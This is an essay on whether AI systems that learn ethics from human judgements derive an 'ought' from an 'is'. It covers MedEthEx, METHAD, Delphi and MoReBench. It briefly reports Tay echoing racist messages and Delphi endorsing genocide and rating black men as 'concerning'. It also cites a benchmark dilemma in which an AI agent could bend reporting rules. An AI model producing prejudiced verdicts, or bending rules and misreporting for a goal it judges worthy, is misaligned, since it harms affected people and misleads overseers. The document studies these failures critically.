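A program that learns from ethicists takes a record of their judgments and produces a rule about what a machine ought to do. In three papers between 2018 and 2021, Hooker and his colleagues asked what justifies this step, and accused several designers of ethical machines of deriving an "ought" from an "is". In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) call the Andersons' approach "one of the better attempts" to avoid this fallacy, but still find it unsatisfactory.

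### Which gap?

All three papers use the philosopher Daniel Singer's definition of the gap, from *Mind the Is-Ought Gap* (2015): "There are no valid arguments from non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion."

The word "relevantly" excludes trick arguments like Arthur Prior's, in which any other claim could replace the moral half of the conclusion. A conclusion is relevantly normative only if it makes a difference to what ought to happen in the situations the premises describe.

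Daniel Singer also proves that this gap exists, given a modest assumption about meaning. He evaluates each sentence at a pair (w, n), where w is a possible world and n is a complete set of norms for acting. The truth of a factual sentence depends only on w, so if it is true in w under one set of norms, it is true in w under all of them. In a valid argument, the conclusion is true wherever all the premises are true. If the premises are factual and true in w, the conclusion must therefore be true in w under every set of norms, so it can't favour one set over another.

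Therefore, even unanimous agreement among bioethicists does not determine whether a doctor must accept a particular refusal or try again to persuade the patient.

### Imitating people and anchoring machines

In 2018, Kim and colleagues divided value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on human values, into two main types. Mimetic alignment imitates human activity that bears on values, such as people's preferences, survey answers and ways of talking. Anchored alignment ties a machine's behaviour to things valuable in themselves, such as honesty or health. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would always be honest. An anchored system with a mimetic part is a hybrid.

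Their clear example of mimetic alignment is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn conversation from other users. Some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, Tay replied in the same style, and Microsoft shut it down.

Tay shows the danger of copying people without a filter, but it is an odd example of a fallacy, because a fallacy is a bad argument and Tay made no argument about what it ought to say. Someone who concluded that Tay's messages were acceptable because Twitter users write such things would have committed the fallacy, but Microsoft evidently didn't conclude that.

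Johnson and Kuipers' robotic wheelchair also copied people, and it learned from pedestrians to keep to the right. Kim and colleagues think it could have become a "demon wheelchair" if it had learned from a jostling crowd in New York. It behaved well because its designers gave it well-behaved pedestrians to copy. In 2019, Kim and colleagues said this choice avoided the fallacy, because the designers applied ethical principles when they selected the training data.

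Another of their examples is the Moral Machine, a website from the MIT Media Lab that has collected more than 30 million answers about whom a driverless car should save in a crash. Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues used a voting method to turn such answers into decisions for cars. Kim and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning as follows:

1. People collectively gave the most points to saving the passenger.
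2. The option with the most points is the right thing to do.
3. So saving the passenger is the right thing to do.

This argument is valid, but the claim connecting points with rightness is doubtful. Kim and colleagues note that delegates in Pennsylvania voted 77 to 45 in the 1830s to deny black men the right to vote.

They classify the Andersons' system as a hybrid. It relies on facts about what ethicists believe, but the Andersons chose ethicists because they think the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people are more likely than just anyone's to reflect what really has value.

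By the standard that Kim and colleagues apply to the wheelchair, this should be enough to clear the Andersons of the fallacy. The Andersons chose which people to learn from, which duties to start with and which cases to include, and all of those choices involve ethical judgement. Critics can still argue that the Andersons chose badly or can't justify their choices, but that is a different objection from saying that they derived an "ought" from an "is".

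### The dilemma

Kim and colleagues make this kind of charge in their 2019 paper. They describe two ways the Andersons could avoid the fallacy and argue that neither is satisfactory.

Perhaps ethicists are reliable indicators of valid principles:

1. On this view, the Andersons don't infer principles from ethicists' intuitions. They assume, as a matter of fact, that ethicists' intuitions are likely to match valid principles, or at least likelier to than the average person's.
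2. Nobody can evaluate that assumption without identifying valid principles independently of ethicists' opinions, and the Andersons don't explain how to do this.
3. Even if somebody could identify them, the evidence doesn't support the assumption, because experts disagree and their intuitions are much like other people's.
4. In any case, anyone who had the principles could use them directly and leave out the ethicists.

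Or perhaps ethicists perceive right and wrong, as Ross held:

5. On this view, rightness is a "non-natural" property of actions. Careful reflection reveals it in roughly the way that reflection reveals the truths of logic, so nobody has to derive it from facts about nature.
6. But non-natural properties are mysterious, which has helped to prevent wide acceptance of Ross's theory.
7. The theory is hard to put into practice when thoughtful experts disagree.
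8. It doesn't show how principles that people know by intuition combine with observation of the world.

### Checking ethicists without an answer key

Ethicists can be evaluated without independent principles. Kim and colleagues do so themselves when they cite experiments in which irrelevant details change people's moral judgements. Those results counted against ethicists, so better results could have counted in their favour. They wouldn't have been proof, since judgements that irrelevant details don't change can still be wrong.

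Independent principles wouldn't necessarily make ethicists redundant either. Doctors can check a cheap blood test against biopsies in a few hundred patients, then use the blood test on everyone else. In the same way, someone could use a trustworthy but slow principle to check ethicists' verdicts on a sample of cases, then rely on the ethicists for the rest. This would make sense if the principle were hard to apply, as Hooker and Kim's principles often are. They can require someone to work out, for example, how all drivers would respond to constant sirens. But if a computer could apply the principle by itself, Kim and colleagues would be right that it should.

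### Ross's duties without Ross's metaphysics

The Andersons can use Ross's list of duties without sharing his belief in non-natural properties. They need only claim that some moral judgements are credible before anyone has derived them from a theory. People who disagree about what makes a moral judgement true can accept that claim, just as people who disagree about what numbers are can do the same sums.

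The dilemma leaves out reflective equilibrium, the method the Andersons say they follow, which doesn't require Ross's metaphysics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, advocates of the method don't have to claim special credentials for any set of beliefs. Every belief remains open to revision and is justified by its fit with the others.

But the Andersons can claim this option only if their method works that way. The Encyclopedia says that merely fitting principles to existing judgements is like describing a speaker's grammar. A linguist who works out the grammar doesn't go on to ask whether the speaker ought to have it. In the same way, MedEthEx's principle could describe very well how a few bioethicists think and still leave open whether doctors should follow it.

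The Encyclopedia gives a medical example of a judgement that might change. Many people at first think that rationing treatment by age is as bad as rationing it by race. But everyone ages, whereas people don't change race, so a policy that treats people differently at different ages can still treat them equally over their whole lives. On reflection, some people may decide that age rationing is sometimes acceptable. A program that kept their original judgement would still treat rationing by age as being as bad as rationing by race.

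The complaint that intuition doesn't combine with observation is weak, because the Andersons' eldercare robot combines the two. It observes that a patient has missed a dose and calculates how much harm the delay could have done so far. Its principle then determines whether that much harm justifies a reminder.

### What an ethicist's score expresses

The accusation of deriving an "ought" from an "is" assumes that the program's data are facts about ethicists. But an ethicist who enters "accept" as the right answer is judging what the doctor ought to do rather than reporting on her own opinions, just as a teacher who gives an essay 65% is judging the essay. On this reading, the data include normative claims such as "The doctor ought to accept this refusal", and the program derives an "ought" from other "oughts".

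That meets the condition that Kim and colleagues set in 2018. They write it as

Nc ∧ Gc → Np

where Nc means that the conclusion is normative, Gc that the premises alone ground it, and Np that at least one premise is normative. If the ethicist's verdicts are among the premises, Np is true.

This is a good reply for an ethicist who uses GenEth to work out the implications of her own views. It is less useful to a hospital manager who is thinking of buying the robot. He hasn't made those judgements himself and knows only that the ethicists made them, so he has to reason like this:

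1. Ethicists who know this field agree that the doctor ought to accept the refusal.
2. When such ethicists agree about a clear case, they are usually right.
3. So the doctor probably ought to accept the refusal.

There is no fallacy here either. But a survey can confirm only that the ethicists agree. The manager needs some other reason to believe that they are usually right.

### Evidence instead of proof

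The Andersons could also point out that they never claimed to prove anything. In a valid argument, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Daniel Singer says in a footnote that his result doesn't cover arguments whose conclusions go beyond their premises, and that each kind of inductive reasoning would need separate treatment.

The Andersons' programs use induction, so the definition that Kim and colleagues adopt doesn't strictly apply to them. Even if all four of MedEthEx's training verdicts are right, they don't guarantee that its principle is right about the other 14 cases.

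In *What kind of is-ought gap is there*, Magnus and Mandle (2014) develop the comparison with science. Past observations don't logically imply anything about the future, but scientists are still right to make predictions. Magnus and Mandle argue that people can move from facts to norms in a similar way. If Nate is about to step into an open pit without noticing, a bystander can conclude that she ought to warn him.

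A philosopher might insist on adding the premise that people should warn others about pits. Magnus and Mandle think it is equally legitimate to treat the step as a reasonable inference without that premise, and that the choice is practical. It is better to shout a warning than to spend time looking for premises. But stating the premise gives two people something to discuss if one of them comes from a place where people consider it lucky to fall into pits.

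This helps the Andersons less than it might seem, because the risk of error is the same in both forms. Magnus and Mandle borrow an example about melting points from the philosopher John Norton. A chemist who melts one sample of bismuth can infer the melting point of all bismuth, but melting one piece of wax doesn't reveal the melting point of all wax, because wax varies too much in composition. The inference about bismuth is good because bismuth is an element, whether or not the chemist writes that down.

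The Andersons likewise need some connection between what ethicists judge to be right and what is right. They could state it as a premise or build it into a rule of inference. Since this connection is what their critics doubt, they should state it explicitly.

### A premise to close the gap

Kim and colleagues agree that a premise such as "Machines ought to have our values" would make the argument valid, but they reject the premise because most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery. People don't want all the values they observe in one another. If designers remove the bad behaviour from the data, the machine's norms come from the designers' principles instead of observed behaviour.

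These are strong objections to copying the public. The Andersons need a much narrower premise, roughly that a machine with a limited job ought to do what ethicists who know the field agree on in clear cases. Ethicists may cheat as much as anyone, but the program learns from their judgements, not their behaviour. The Andersons have no reason to mind that the machine's norms come partly from the people who chose the data.

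In 2021, Kim and colleagues replied that a premise of this kind lets the problem return "at a deeper level", because someone can ask what facts justify it. But if the is-ought gap is real, facts alone can't justify any moral premise, including the critics' own. A fairer test is whether moral and factual reasons together support the premise.

The Andersons have some moral and some factual reasons for using ethicists' verdicts. Morally, patients deserve a rule that somebody has thought about and can explain. Ethicists may also be better than programmers at noticing considerations such as consent, a factual claim that researchers could test. These reasons don't show that ethicists' verdicts are usually right, but they could justify using the verdicts until someone finds a better source.

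### The charge of circularity

Kim and colleagues also argued in 2021 that a learning system copies whatever is in its training data, including prejudice, so people need moral principles to judge whether the data are good. Using the system to produce those principles would be "viciously circular". They considered getting better data from philosophers' opinions, as the Andersons did, but rejected this because philosophers are biased too.

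A program's agreement with the verdicts it learned from is no evidence that they are right. MedEthEx, for example, agreed with its four training verdicts because it had to reproduce them. But a principle can cast doubt on a verdict that it wasn't built to fit. If a program learns a simple rule from 19 of an ethicist's verdicts, and the rule conflicts with her twentieth, she has a reason to reconsider the twentieth case, just as a scientist might repeat one measurement that is far out of line with the rest.

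Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method, proposed a stricter safeguard. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, his independence constraint allows a background theory to support a moral principle only if the theory rests on different judgements from those that support the principle, so that the same judgements do not count twice.

MedEthEx's principle has little independent support of this kind. Researchers could look for some by asking patients, months later, whether they were glad that a doctor had tried again to change their minds. The answers would be facts about patients, so drawing a moral conclusion from them would also require a moral premise, but they wouldn't depend on the ethicists' verdicts.

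The 2021 paper also contrasts opaque learning systems with systems that follow explicit rules. The Andersons' programs learn from examples but produce rules anyone can read, so they don't fit this contrast. Readable rules make mistakes easier to find, but they don't rebut the charge of circularity, which is about where the verdicts come from.

### Do intuitions deserve any weight?

Philosophers were already arguing about this in the 1970s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reflective equilibrium is controversial because it gives people's moral judgements initial weight, not because it lets people revise them.

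In 1973, R.M. Hare attacked the way Rawls used the method. Rawls asked which principles of justice people would choose under fair conditions, but he was prepared to adjust the conditions until the chosen principles matched people's considered judgements. Critics such as Hare think a choice made under conditions adjusted for this purpose can't justify the principles it produces. Brandt's complaint that nobody had shown firmly held moral beliefs to be credible applies even without such adjustments.

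The utilitarian Peter Singer argued in 1974, in Edward's (2023) summary, that a moral theory is true if it follows from self-evident propositions, however many intuitions it conflicts with. In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer (2005) added an argument from science. If common moral intuitions are a "biological residue" of evolution, it isn't clear why they should have any normative force. *Fresh Air?* explains that he thought research by the psychologist Joshua Greene undermined the use of intuitions as data for testing moral principles.

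This argument is hard to limit to only some moral convictions. Evolution presumably also shaped the conviction that suffering is bad, which utilitarians need. Peter Singer could reply that this conviction is self-evident on reflection, but evolution could also explain why it seems self-evident.

Critics of intuition tend to use it themselves. Sandberg (2011) defends reflective equilibrium partly by examining the method Peter Singer favours in his book *Practical Ethics*. *Is it reasonable to rely on intuition in ethics* (2015) points out that Singer has also argued from one specific ethical claim to another, as Judith Jarvis Thomson did in her paper on abortion. Thomson starts from the claim that a man who wakes up in hospital connected to a sick violinist may disconnect himself, even if the violinist will die unless he can use the man's kidneys for nine months. Singer's best-known argument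 starts from the claim that a passer-by ought to save a child drowning in a shallow pond.

The most important defence for the Andersons comes from Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*. If people could derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, they could easily justify those principles. Since they can't, Knight argues, they have little choice but to appeal to human judgement of some kind. The is-ought gap is therefore a reason to use moral judgements as premises, and Kim and colleagues can't cite it to rule them out.

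That leaves the question of which judgements to use. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a person can have the ability, opportunity and desire to judge correctly and still be confident in a gross mistake. Most defenders of reflective equilibrium don't try to screen out all unjustified judgements in advance. They expect to find them by comparing judgements with rival principles and arguments. The Andersons' method includes much less of this comparison, so it needs more reliable judgements to start with.

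### The critics' own starting point

Kim and colleagues want "independently defensible" principles, which they base on the universality of reason. But they say in 2019 and 2021 that they aren't trying to defend their principles in detail. That is reasonable in a paper about how to build ethical machines, though the Andersons could say the same about their own work.

The universality of reason also raises the is-ought problem. If it only describes how rational agents think, it can't show that stealing is wrong without a further premise that people ought to think that way. If it is a norm, such as "Agents ought to be consistent", there is no fallacy, but the norm needs a defense. The formulas suggest it is a norm, because they refer to what rationality *requires* an agent to believe.

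Kim and colleagues do sketch a defence of coherence. They think behaviour counts as free action only if the agent has coherent reasons for it, so anyone who acts is already committed to coherence. Somebody who asks "Why should I be coherent?" is asking for a reason, and can hardly claim not to care about reasons. This is a better defence than an ethicist can give for a bare verdict. But it supports only coherence in general, and the case against stealing depends on the stronger claim that choosing for oneself means choosing for everyone.

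Other parts of their position look a lot like intuition. In 2018, Kim and colleagues gave examples of intrinsic values: honesty, fairness, health, happiness, the right to physical security and environmental integrity. They said the worth of health "stands on its own two feet", and Ross could have said the same about keeping promises.

They also explain in a footnote that a machine that is "always" honest may still lie in "well-known exceptions from moral philosophy", such as when a madman with a gun asks where your spouse is. Hooker and Kim can probably derive this exception from their generalization principle, as they did for the people who protected Anne Frank. But Kant held that one may not lie even to a murderer at the door. Most people are sure he was wrong, and they didn't need a proof in modal logic to become sure.

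The critics' approach has the advantage of resting on a few general claims that anyone can examine, whereas the Andersons' principles rest on many separate verdicts whose causes may be unknown. But a mistake in one general claim could affect every rule in the machine, while a mistaken verdict may affect only one clause.

### Every method that learns from people

In *The Specification Trap*, which first appeared in December 2025, Spizzirri (2026) applies the is-ought objection to every method that learns values from human data. The targets include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind those people prefer. They also include inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, and Constitutional AI, in which a model revises its answers to fit written principles.

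According to Spizzirri, a person's choice of answer A over answer B might reflect a deep ethical commitment, a whim, social conformity, a misunderstanding or an attempt to influence the AI's future answers. The record would look the same in every case. Spizzirri concludes that no amount of behavioural data could resolve the ambiguity, because what people choose and what they ought to choose are logically distinct.

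This argument combines two problems. The first is whether someone acted on conviction or misread the question. That is a fact about her, and more data can help establish it. A researcher could ask her, or show her the same answers again a week later. The second is whether her conviction is *right*, and no record of her choices can show that. GenEth prompts ethicists for the features behind their verdicts, which reduces the uncertainty about their motives but can't show that the verdicts are correct.

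The argument is least convincing about Constitutional AI. Spizzirri accepts that the written principles are normative, but says that the model learns only which revisions count as compliant. Spizzirri equates the difference between copying a pattern and understanding a principle with the is-ought gap. However, a student who passes an ethics exam without understanding the material has failed to learn something, but hasn't made an invalid inference from facts to norms. The people who wrote the principles can still defend them with moral reasons.

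Spizzirri also considers the view that there are objective moral facts, which good enough data might track. Spizzirri replies that this view doesn't establish which moral theory is correct or how anyone would know that a system had found the facts, but concedes that if such facts exist, alignment becomes a problem of estimation. The Andersons could describe their work that way, with ethicists' verdicts as the measurements. The estimates might be poor, but there would be no logical barrier to making them.

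Spizzirri's argument also applies to the critics' Kantian alternative. Constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard hold that people construct moral truths through a rational procedure. Spizzirri replies that somebody has to choose the procedure, that constructivists disagree radically about its results, and that behavioural data can't show which of them is right. The claim that reason is universal can be challenged in the same way.

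The is-ought gap is one of three problems the paper raises. Spizzirri also argues that some human values conflict in ways that no common scale can settle, and that AI will change the world until fixed definitions of values no longer fit it. Retraining a model periodically isn't enough, because its target stays fixed between updates. Spizzirri would prefer systems whose values keep developing through interaction with people, but admits that nobody knows whether this is achievable.

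Fixed targets are a real problem for the Andersons, since a robot's principle stays the same until an ethicist adds new cases. But continual development wouldn't close the is-ought gap, because how a system came to have its values is just another fact about it. Tay's behaviour also developed through interaction with people. Somebody would still need moral premises to judge whether the resulting values were good.

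## 2020 to 2026: clinical advisers, public opinion and language models

Since 2020, several research teams have used people's moral judgements to train AI systems or to test them, and each team had to decide whose judgements to use. In the Andersons' programs, the same few ethicists scored the actions and said which one was better. Later projects divided these jobs between different people or dropped one of them:

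| System | Purpose | Who scores the details | Who says what is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| METHAD (2022) | Advice on medical treatment | Its developers in training, medical staff in use | Ethics casebooks and the developers' own ethicists |
| Public-opinion framework (2020) | Rules for policies and machines | Whoever writes the cases | The majority of the public |
| Delphi (2021) | Verdicts on everyday situations | Nobody, because it reads plain text | Mainly paid crowd workers in the US |
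| MoReBench (2025) | A test of language models' moral reasoning | Moral philosophers, who weight each point an answer should make | Nobody, because it marks the reasoning and not the conclusion |

### Twenty questions about a patient

METHAD, a "medical ethics advisor" from the Technical University of Munich, is the closest successor to MedEthEx. In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) knew of only one earlier attempt to build an adviser for clinical ethics, the Andersons' MedEthEx, which started with a single dilemma. METHAD handles many kinds of case, from abortion to ending life support, as long as the question is whether to give or continue a treatment.

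Both teams used Beauchamp and Childress's principles but left out justice. The Munich team did so because countries disagree about how to distribute health care fairly. Britain's NHS, for example, tries to get the most benefit from its budget, while the US system has traditionally put individual freedom first.

Medical staff describe a case by answering up to 20 questions, if possible together with the patient. They cover:

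- how much the treatment could lengthen or improve the patient's life, and how likely that is
- how much it could shorten or worsen the patient's life, how likely that is, and how much risk the patient will accept
- whether the patient would prefer a longer life or a better one
- whether the patient is an adult, and how capable they are of making the decision, on a four-step scale

If the patient can't decide, the program takes as input how well any written instructions fit the situation, or how well the person deciding for them knows the patient's wishes. If nobody knows those wishes, the advice should depend only on benefit and harm.

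These questions separate things that MedEthEx combined, such as how bad a harm would be and how likely it is. They also move the scoring from ethicists to medical staff. Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, object that many of the numbers are subjective, so different users could get different advice about the same patient. Quality of life is especially hard to score. The Munich team points out that people who have never had a particular disability often underestimate how good life with it can be. If a nurse makes this mistake, the program will use the resulting score as if it were accurate.

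### How the program learns its weights

METHAD uses a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of 21 concepts joined by 54 weighted arrows. An arrow's weight is positive if the first concept strengthens the second and negative if it weakens it. For example, the arrow from the patient's decision-making capacity to the principle of autonomy has a positive weight.

Each concept has a value. To update it, the program multiplies the value of every concept that influences it by the weight of the connecting arrow, adds up the results, and uses an S-shaped function to turn the total into a number between 0 and 1. It repeats this until the values settle. The value of the last concept is the advice, ranging from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour). A value of 0.5 or more counts as a recommendation to treat.

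A simplified example with made-up weights shows why the weights matter. Suppose the benefit of a treatment has a value of 0.9 and a competent patient's refusal a value of 0.95. With weights of +2 for benefit and -4 for refusal, the total is 1.8 - 3.8 = -2. A common S-shaped function, 1/(1 + e^-x), turns this into 0.12, so the advice is not to treat. If the weight for refusal is only -1, the total is 0.85 and the result is 0.70, so the advice is to treat the patient against his will.

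The developers' ethicists helped choose the concepts and arrows, and a genetic algorithm found the weights. The algorithm starts with random sets of weights, picks those whose answers come closest to the verdicts in the training cases, and combines them into a new generation, with occasional random changes to add variety. It repeats this until the answers are close enough or stop improving.

METHAD's team had considered logical rules like MedEthEx's but thought them too black-and-white, and thought realistic cases would need a very long list of them. The Andersons had chosen rules because they thought fixed weights couldn't capture how duties interact. METHAD's early results gave some support to the Andersons' view, because the system had trouble with the dilemma MedEthEx was built for. When fully competent patients refused very beneficial treatment, its scores for treating them anyway were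 0.3 to 0.6 higher than they should have been.

In *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, Meier (2026) blames the training cases. In most of them, patients wanted the treatments that had large benefits and small risks, so the algorithm had little evidence that a patient's refusal could outweigh the benefits. The team added variations in which autonomy was decisive, and METHAD then did better on refusals than on any other type of case.

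The team could spot this mistake because a competent adult's right to refuse treatment is one of the most settled points in medical ethics. On a less settled question, they might not have known the advice was wrong.

### Forecasting a committee

The team rejected court rulings as a source of verdicts because the law and ethics can differ, and public surveys because they thought no survey could convey all the details of a clinical case. They chose cases from clinical ethics committees, which advise hospitals on difficult decisions. To limit the influence of local customs, they took the cases from seven published collections instead of their own hospital's records.

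The books often suggested an answer. When they didn't, the team's ethicists predicted "which decision clinical ethics committees would most likely take". If an ethicist expected a committee to continue a treatment but thought the treatment ought to stop, the training data would contain only her prediction.

The is-ought objection therefore applies more directly to METHAD than to GenEth, where the ethicist judges what should happen. A forecast of what a committee would decide is a factual claim. Meier and colleagues acknowledge that committees' decisions are not morally objective, and say they want the program to reproduce the advice committees typically give. That aim involves no fallacy, but a doctor who follows the advice needs some reason to think that committees are usually right.

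The objection about unreliable intuitions applies too, although a committee's members can at least correct one another.

### How often METHAD agreed

The team had 69 cases. They trained the program on two thirds of them, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with three different splits. The table shows how often METHAD agreed with the verdicts on cases it hadn't seen.

| Type of case | Cases | Agreement |
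|---|---|---|
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 83% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 75% |
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 92% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 81% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 60% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 68% |
| Mental health | 3 | 27% |
| All cases | 69 | 75% |

On the training cases, it agreed 92% of the time. A drop is normal with so little data, since each split left only about 46 original cases to find the weights of 54 arrows. The mental health result comes from too few cases to mean much, but 60% on futile treatment is not much better than tossing a coin. Meier considers 75% good for a pilot study but too low for use in hospitals.

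These figures also don't show how strong the disagreements were. A score of 0.6 from the ethicists and 0.45 from METHAD counts as disagreement, while 1.0 (certain) from the ethicists and 0.55 (almost undecided) from METHAD counts as agreement.

### What bioethicists objected to

The website for Meier, Hein and colleagues' project, *METHAD*, lists more than two dozen commentaries. In *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022) compare METHAD with programs that detect lung cancer. Those programs can outperform radiologists because their training data include scans that radiologists misread, labelled with the diagnosis that doctors later confirmed. METHAD learns only from the committees' verdicts, so Demaree-Cotton and colleagues think it could at best match the committees.

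A program can be more consistent than the people it copies, and Demaree-Cotton and colleagues accept that pooling the verdicts of many committees could even out the failings of any one of them. But pooling removes only the mistakes that vary between committees, so the program will still learn any bias they all share.

They also think the training cases are too easy. An unconscious adult should clearly have painful surgery that will probably save their life. It is much less clear whether a child should spend three months in painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable quality of life, as in the British case of Charlie Gard. Trade-offs that are right in easy cases may be wrong in hard ones. The Andersons' method has the same problem, since they deliberately choose cases on which ethicists agree.

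Demaree-Cotton and colleagues suggest that METHAD could be useful even if its verdicts are wrong. It could show a committee that some weights favour stopping a treatment and others favour continuing it, and the members could then discuss which weights they accept. This would help because people often can't tell how much each consideration influenced their intuitions.

They are also more open to public opinion than the Munich team. They propose training a program on a very large number of ordinary people's judgements about short, simple cases, and perhaps adjusting these judgements and moral principles to fit each other. In a footnote, they add that researchers may first need to check that the judgements don't change with irrelevant details of wording.

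Coin and Dubljević argue that METHAD is biased towards treatment, partly because its scale has no neutral midpoint. The missing midpoint matters little if its only effect is that an exact tie at 0.5 counts as approval. Their other, more serious reason is that METHAD counts consequences twice, as benefit and as harm, and doesn't count fairness at all.

Their own model scores the agent, the deed and the consequences from -2 to +2, with 0 for missing information. They would test the scores on many groups of people, and at first let machines decide only when all three scores point the same way. But they would have a rescue robot consider, among other things, "is a particular person more worthy of saving?" Many people would find that question more alarming than anything in METHAD.

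Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Justice*, say that leaving justice out of a program like METHAD is unethical, because the program would operate in a health system that is already unequal. They would train it on the values of the patients, families and communities its advice affects. This wouldn't close the is-ought gap, since patients' values are facts about patients. But people should have a say in decisions about their own care, and that is a good reason to ask them even if they are no wiser than ethicists.

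In another commentary, Sauerbrei, Hallowell and Kerasidou call METHAD "a classic example of technical sweetness", because they think its makers built it without first considering what good it would do. In Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Soon Could Transform the Field of Clinical Ethics*, Meier says the team never intended to make a clinical product that would replace human decisions.

### Asking the public

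By the time the Munich team rejected surveys, the Andersons had found a use for them. The best-known such survey is the Moral Machine, an MIT website about driverless cars. People choose, for example, between saving a young person and an old one, and the pattern of answers differs between cultures.

Researchers have used the answers to estimate how much weight people in each region give to such characteristics. Kim and colleagues see no fallacy in this if it only describes what people prefer. But if designers use the results to program cars, a society that values a minority's lives less would pass its prejudice on to the cars. The survey never mentions race, which the designers could cite in their defence, but leaving race out is an ethical choice and makes the survey a less accurate record of what people value.

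People's answers also depend on the role they imagine themselves in. The Munich team cites a 2016 study in which most people wanted driverless cars to minimise total deaths but preferred a car that would protect its own passengers at all costs. Surveys of citizens and of car buyers could therefore produce conflicting rules.

In 2020 Edmond Awad, who led the Moral Machine study, worked with the Andersons and Beishui Liao on a framework for combining ethical principles with public opinion on policies where values conflict. Researchers write short cases that force a choice between the values and ask the public what should happen in each one. They then use machine learning to search for principles that fit the answers, much as GenEth does with an ethicist's verdicts. Governments can debate the resulting rule, which machines can also follow.

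Replacing an ethicist with a majority creates a new difficulty, because majorities can contradict themselves even when every voter is consistent. Suppose three people rank a car's options:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Brake | Swerve left | Swerve right |
| Ben | Swerve left | Swerve right | Brake |
| Cat | Swerve right | Brake | Swerve left |

Two of the three prefer braking to swerving left, two prefer swerving left to swerving right, and two prefer swerving right to braking. No ranking of the options fits all three majorities. An ethicist who gave these answers could reconsider one of them, but no single person here holds all three majority preferences and could do the same.

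### Why Susan Leigh Anderson changed her mind

In the 2021 discussion by Anderson and colleagues, Susan Leigh Anderson says that talking to Awad persuaded her to give the public a say in what driverless cars do when someone may die. She starts from the premise that causing the least harm must be a central concern of any policy. She expects the cars to do less harm than human drivers, but the public is resisting them, partly because one killed somebody in Arizona. She thinks the cars should follow the majority's view, probably separately in each society, if that might win people over.

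Neither main objection defeats this argument. It starts from a moral premise, so it doesn't derive an "ought" from facts alone. The reliability of the public's intuitions also matters little, because the purpose of asking people is to win their acceptance, not to find the right answer.

The argument's weakness is that it could justify almost any rule that made people accept the cars. If a majority would accept only cars that gave priority to rich pedestrians, and the cars would still save lives overall, the argument would support building them that way. Anderson could appeal to a duty of justice, but then ethicists would be deciding which majority preferences to follow. She expects people, including ethicists, to challenge bad policies and gradually replace them, as they do with laws.

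### Delphi and the crowd

Delphi relies much more heavily on ordinary people's judgements. Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released it in October 2021 as a website where anyone could describe a situation and get a short moral verdict. They had trained a neural language model on about 1.7 million moral judgements, mostly from crowd workers in the US. Delphi has no list of duties and no readable principle, so a user can't trace a verdict back to the cases behind it.

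Crowd workers who checked Delphi's answers accepted about 92% of them. But as Nautilus points out, accuracy here means agreement with human opinion, which can be wrong.

Users soon got some terrible answers from Delphi, including that you should commit genocide if it makes everybody happy. It also rated a white man walking towards you at night as okay but a black man doing the same as "concerning". The genocide answer looks like a failure to understand the question, with the pleasant phrase outweighing the horrifying one. The other looks like prejudice, which could have come from the crowd workers or from the model's earlier training text.

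Asking a more representative group of people might not improve Delphi's answers. Nautilus suggests that Delphi's judges were probably more left-leaning than humanity as a whole, and that a representative sample might make its answers more disturbing. Anyone who would consider those answers worse is using a moral standard that doesn't come from the survey.

Jiang and colleagues make more modest claims in the journal version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They describe Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgements of participants in the US, and acknowledge its biases and limited awareness of other cultures. They also experiment with combining the crowd's judgements with explicit principles.

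Like the Andersons, they appeal to Rawls, whose competent judges needed no training in ethics. That description fits crowd workers better than it fits professional ethicists, but Rawls also required inquiry, and someone judging a one-line description can do very little of it.

Using Delphi to predict what Americans would say involves no fallacy, but both objections apply when it is used as a source of moral advice. Its makers can't reply that the judges had any special expertise.

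### Philosophers as examiners

For *MoReBench* (2025), Chiu, Lee and colleagues went back to experts but asked them for criteria instead of verdicts. They recruited 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy, nearly two thirds of them with doctorates, and collected 1,000 dilemmas. In one, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show that they care, and the user asks whether to force themselves to eat it. In another, an AI research agent could give sick children priority for scarce medicine by bending the reporting rules.

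An expert wrote at least 20 criteria for each dilemma, such as points that a good answer should consider or advice it should avoid. The expert gave each criterion a weight from +3 (critically important) to -3 (critically detrimental), and a second expert reviewed the list. The lists contain 23,018 criteria in total. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets. An answer gets full marks if it meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones.

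The experts don't have to agree on the right conclusion, so the test can include disputed cases that the Andersons' method has to avoid. To check that the criteria didn't favour either side, other experts wrote good answers defending opposite conclusions for 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets of answers averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. That difference could easily be due to chance, though a sample of 30 could miss a small bias.

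Models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did well on avoiding harmful advice, where the average was around 80%, but met fewer than half the criteria for weighing considerations against each other. Their scores barely correlated with their results in mathematics and programming, and the largest model in a family was usually not the best. Chiu and colleagues suspect that smaller models write out more of their reasoning and so have more chances to meet a criterion.

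The objection about unreliable intuitions is weaker here than it is for verdicts, because philosophers can agree that an answer should mention a patient's wishes even if they disagree about what to do. The objection still applies to the weights, since choosing between +2 and +3 is much like choosing a duty score in MedEthEx. The second expert isn't a fully independent check, because they reviewed someone else's list instead of writing their own.

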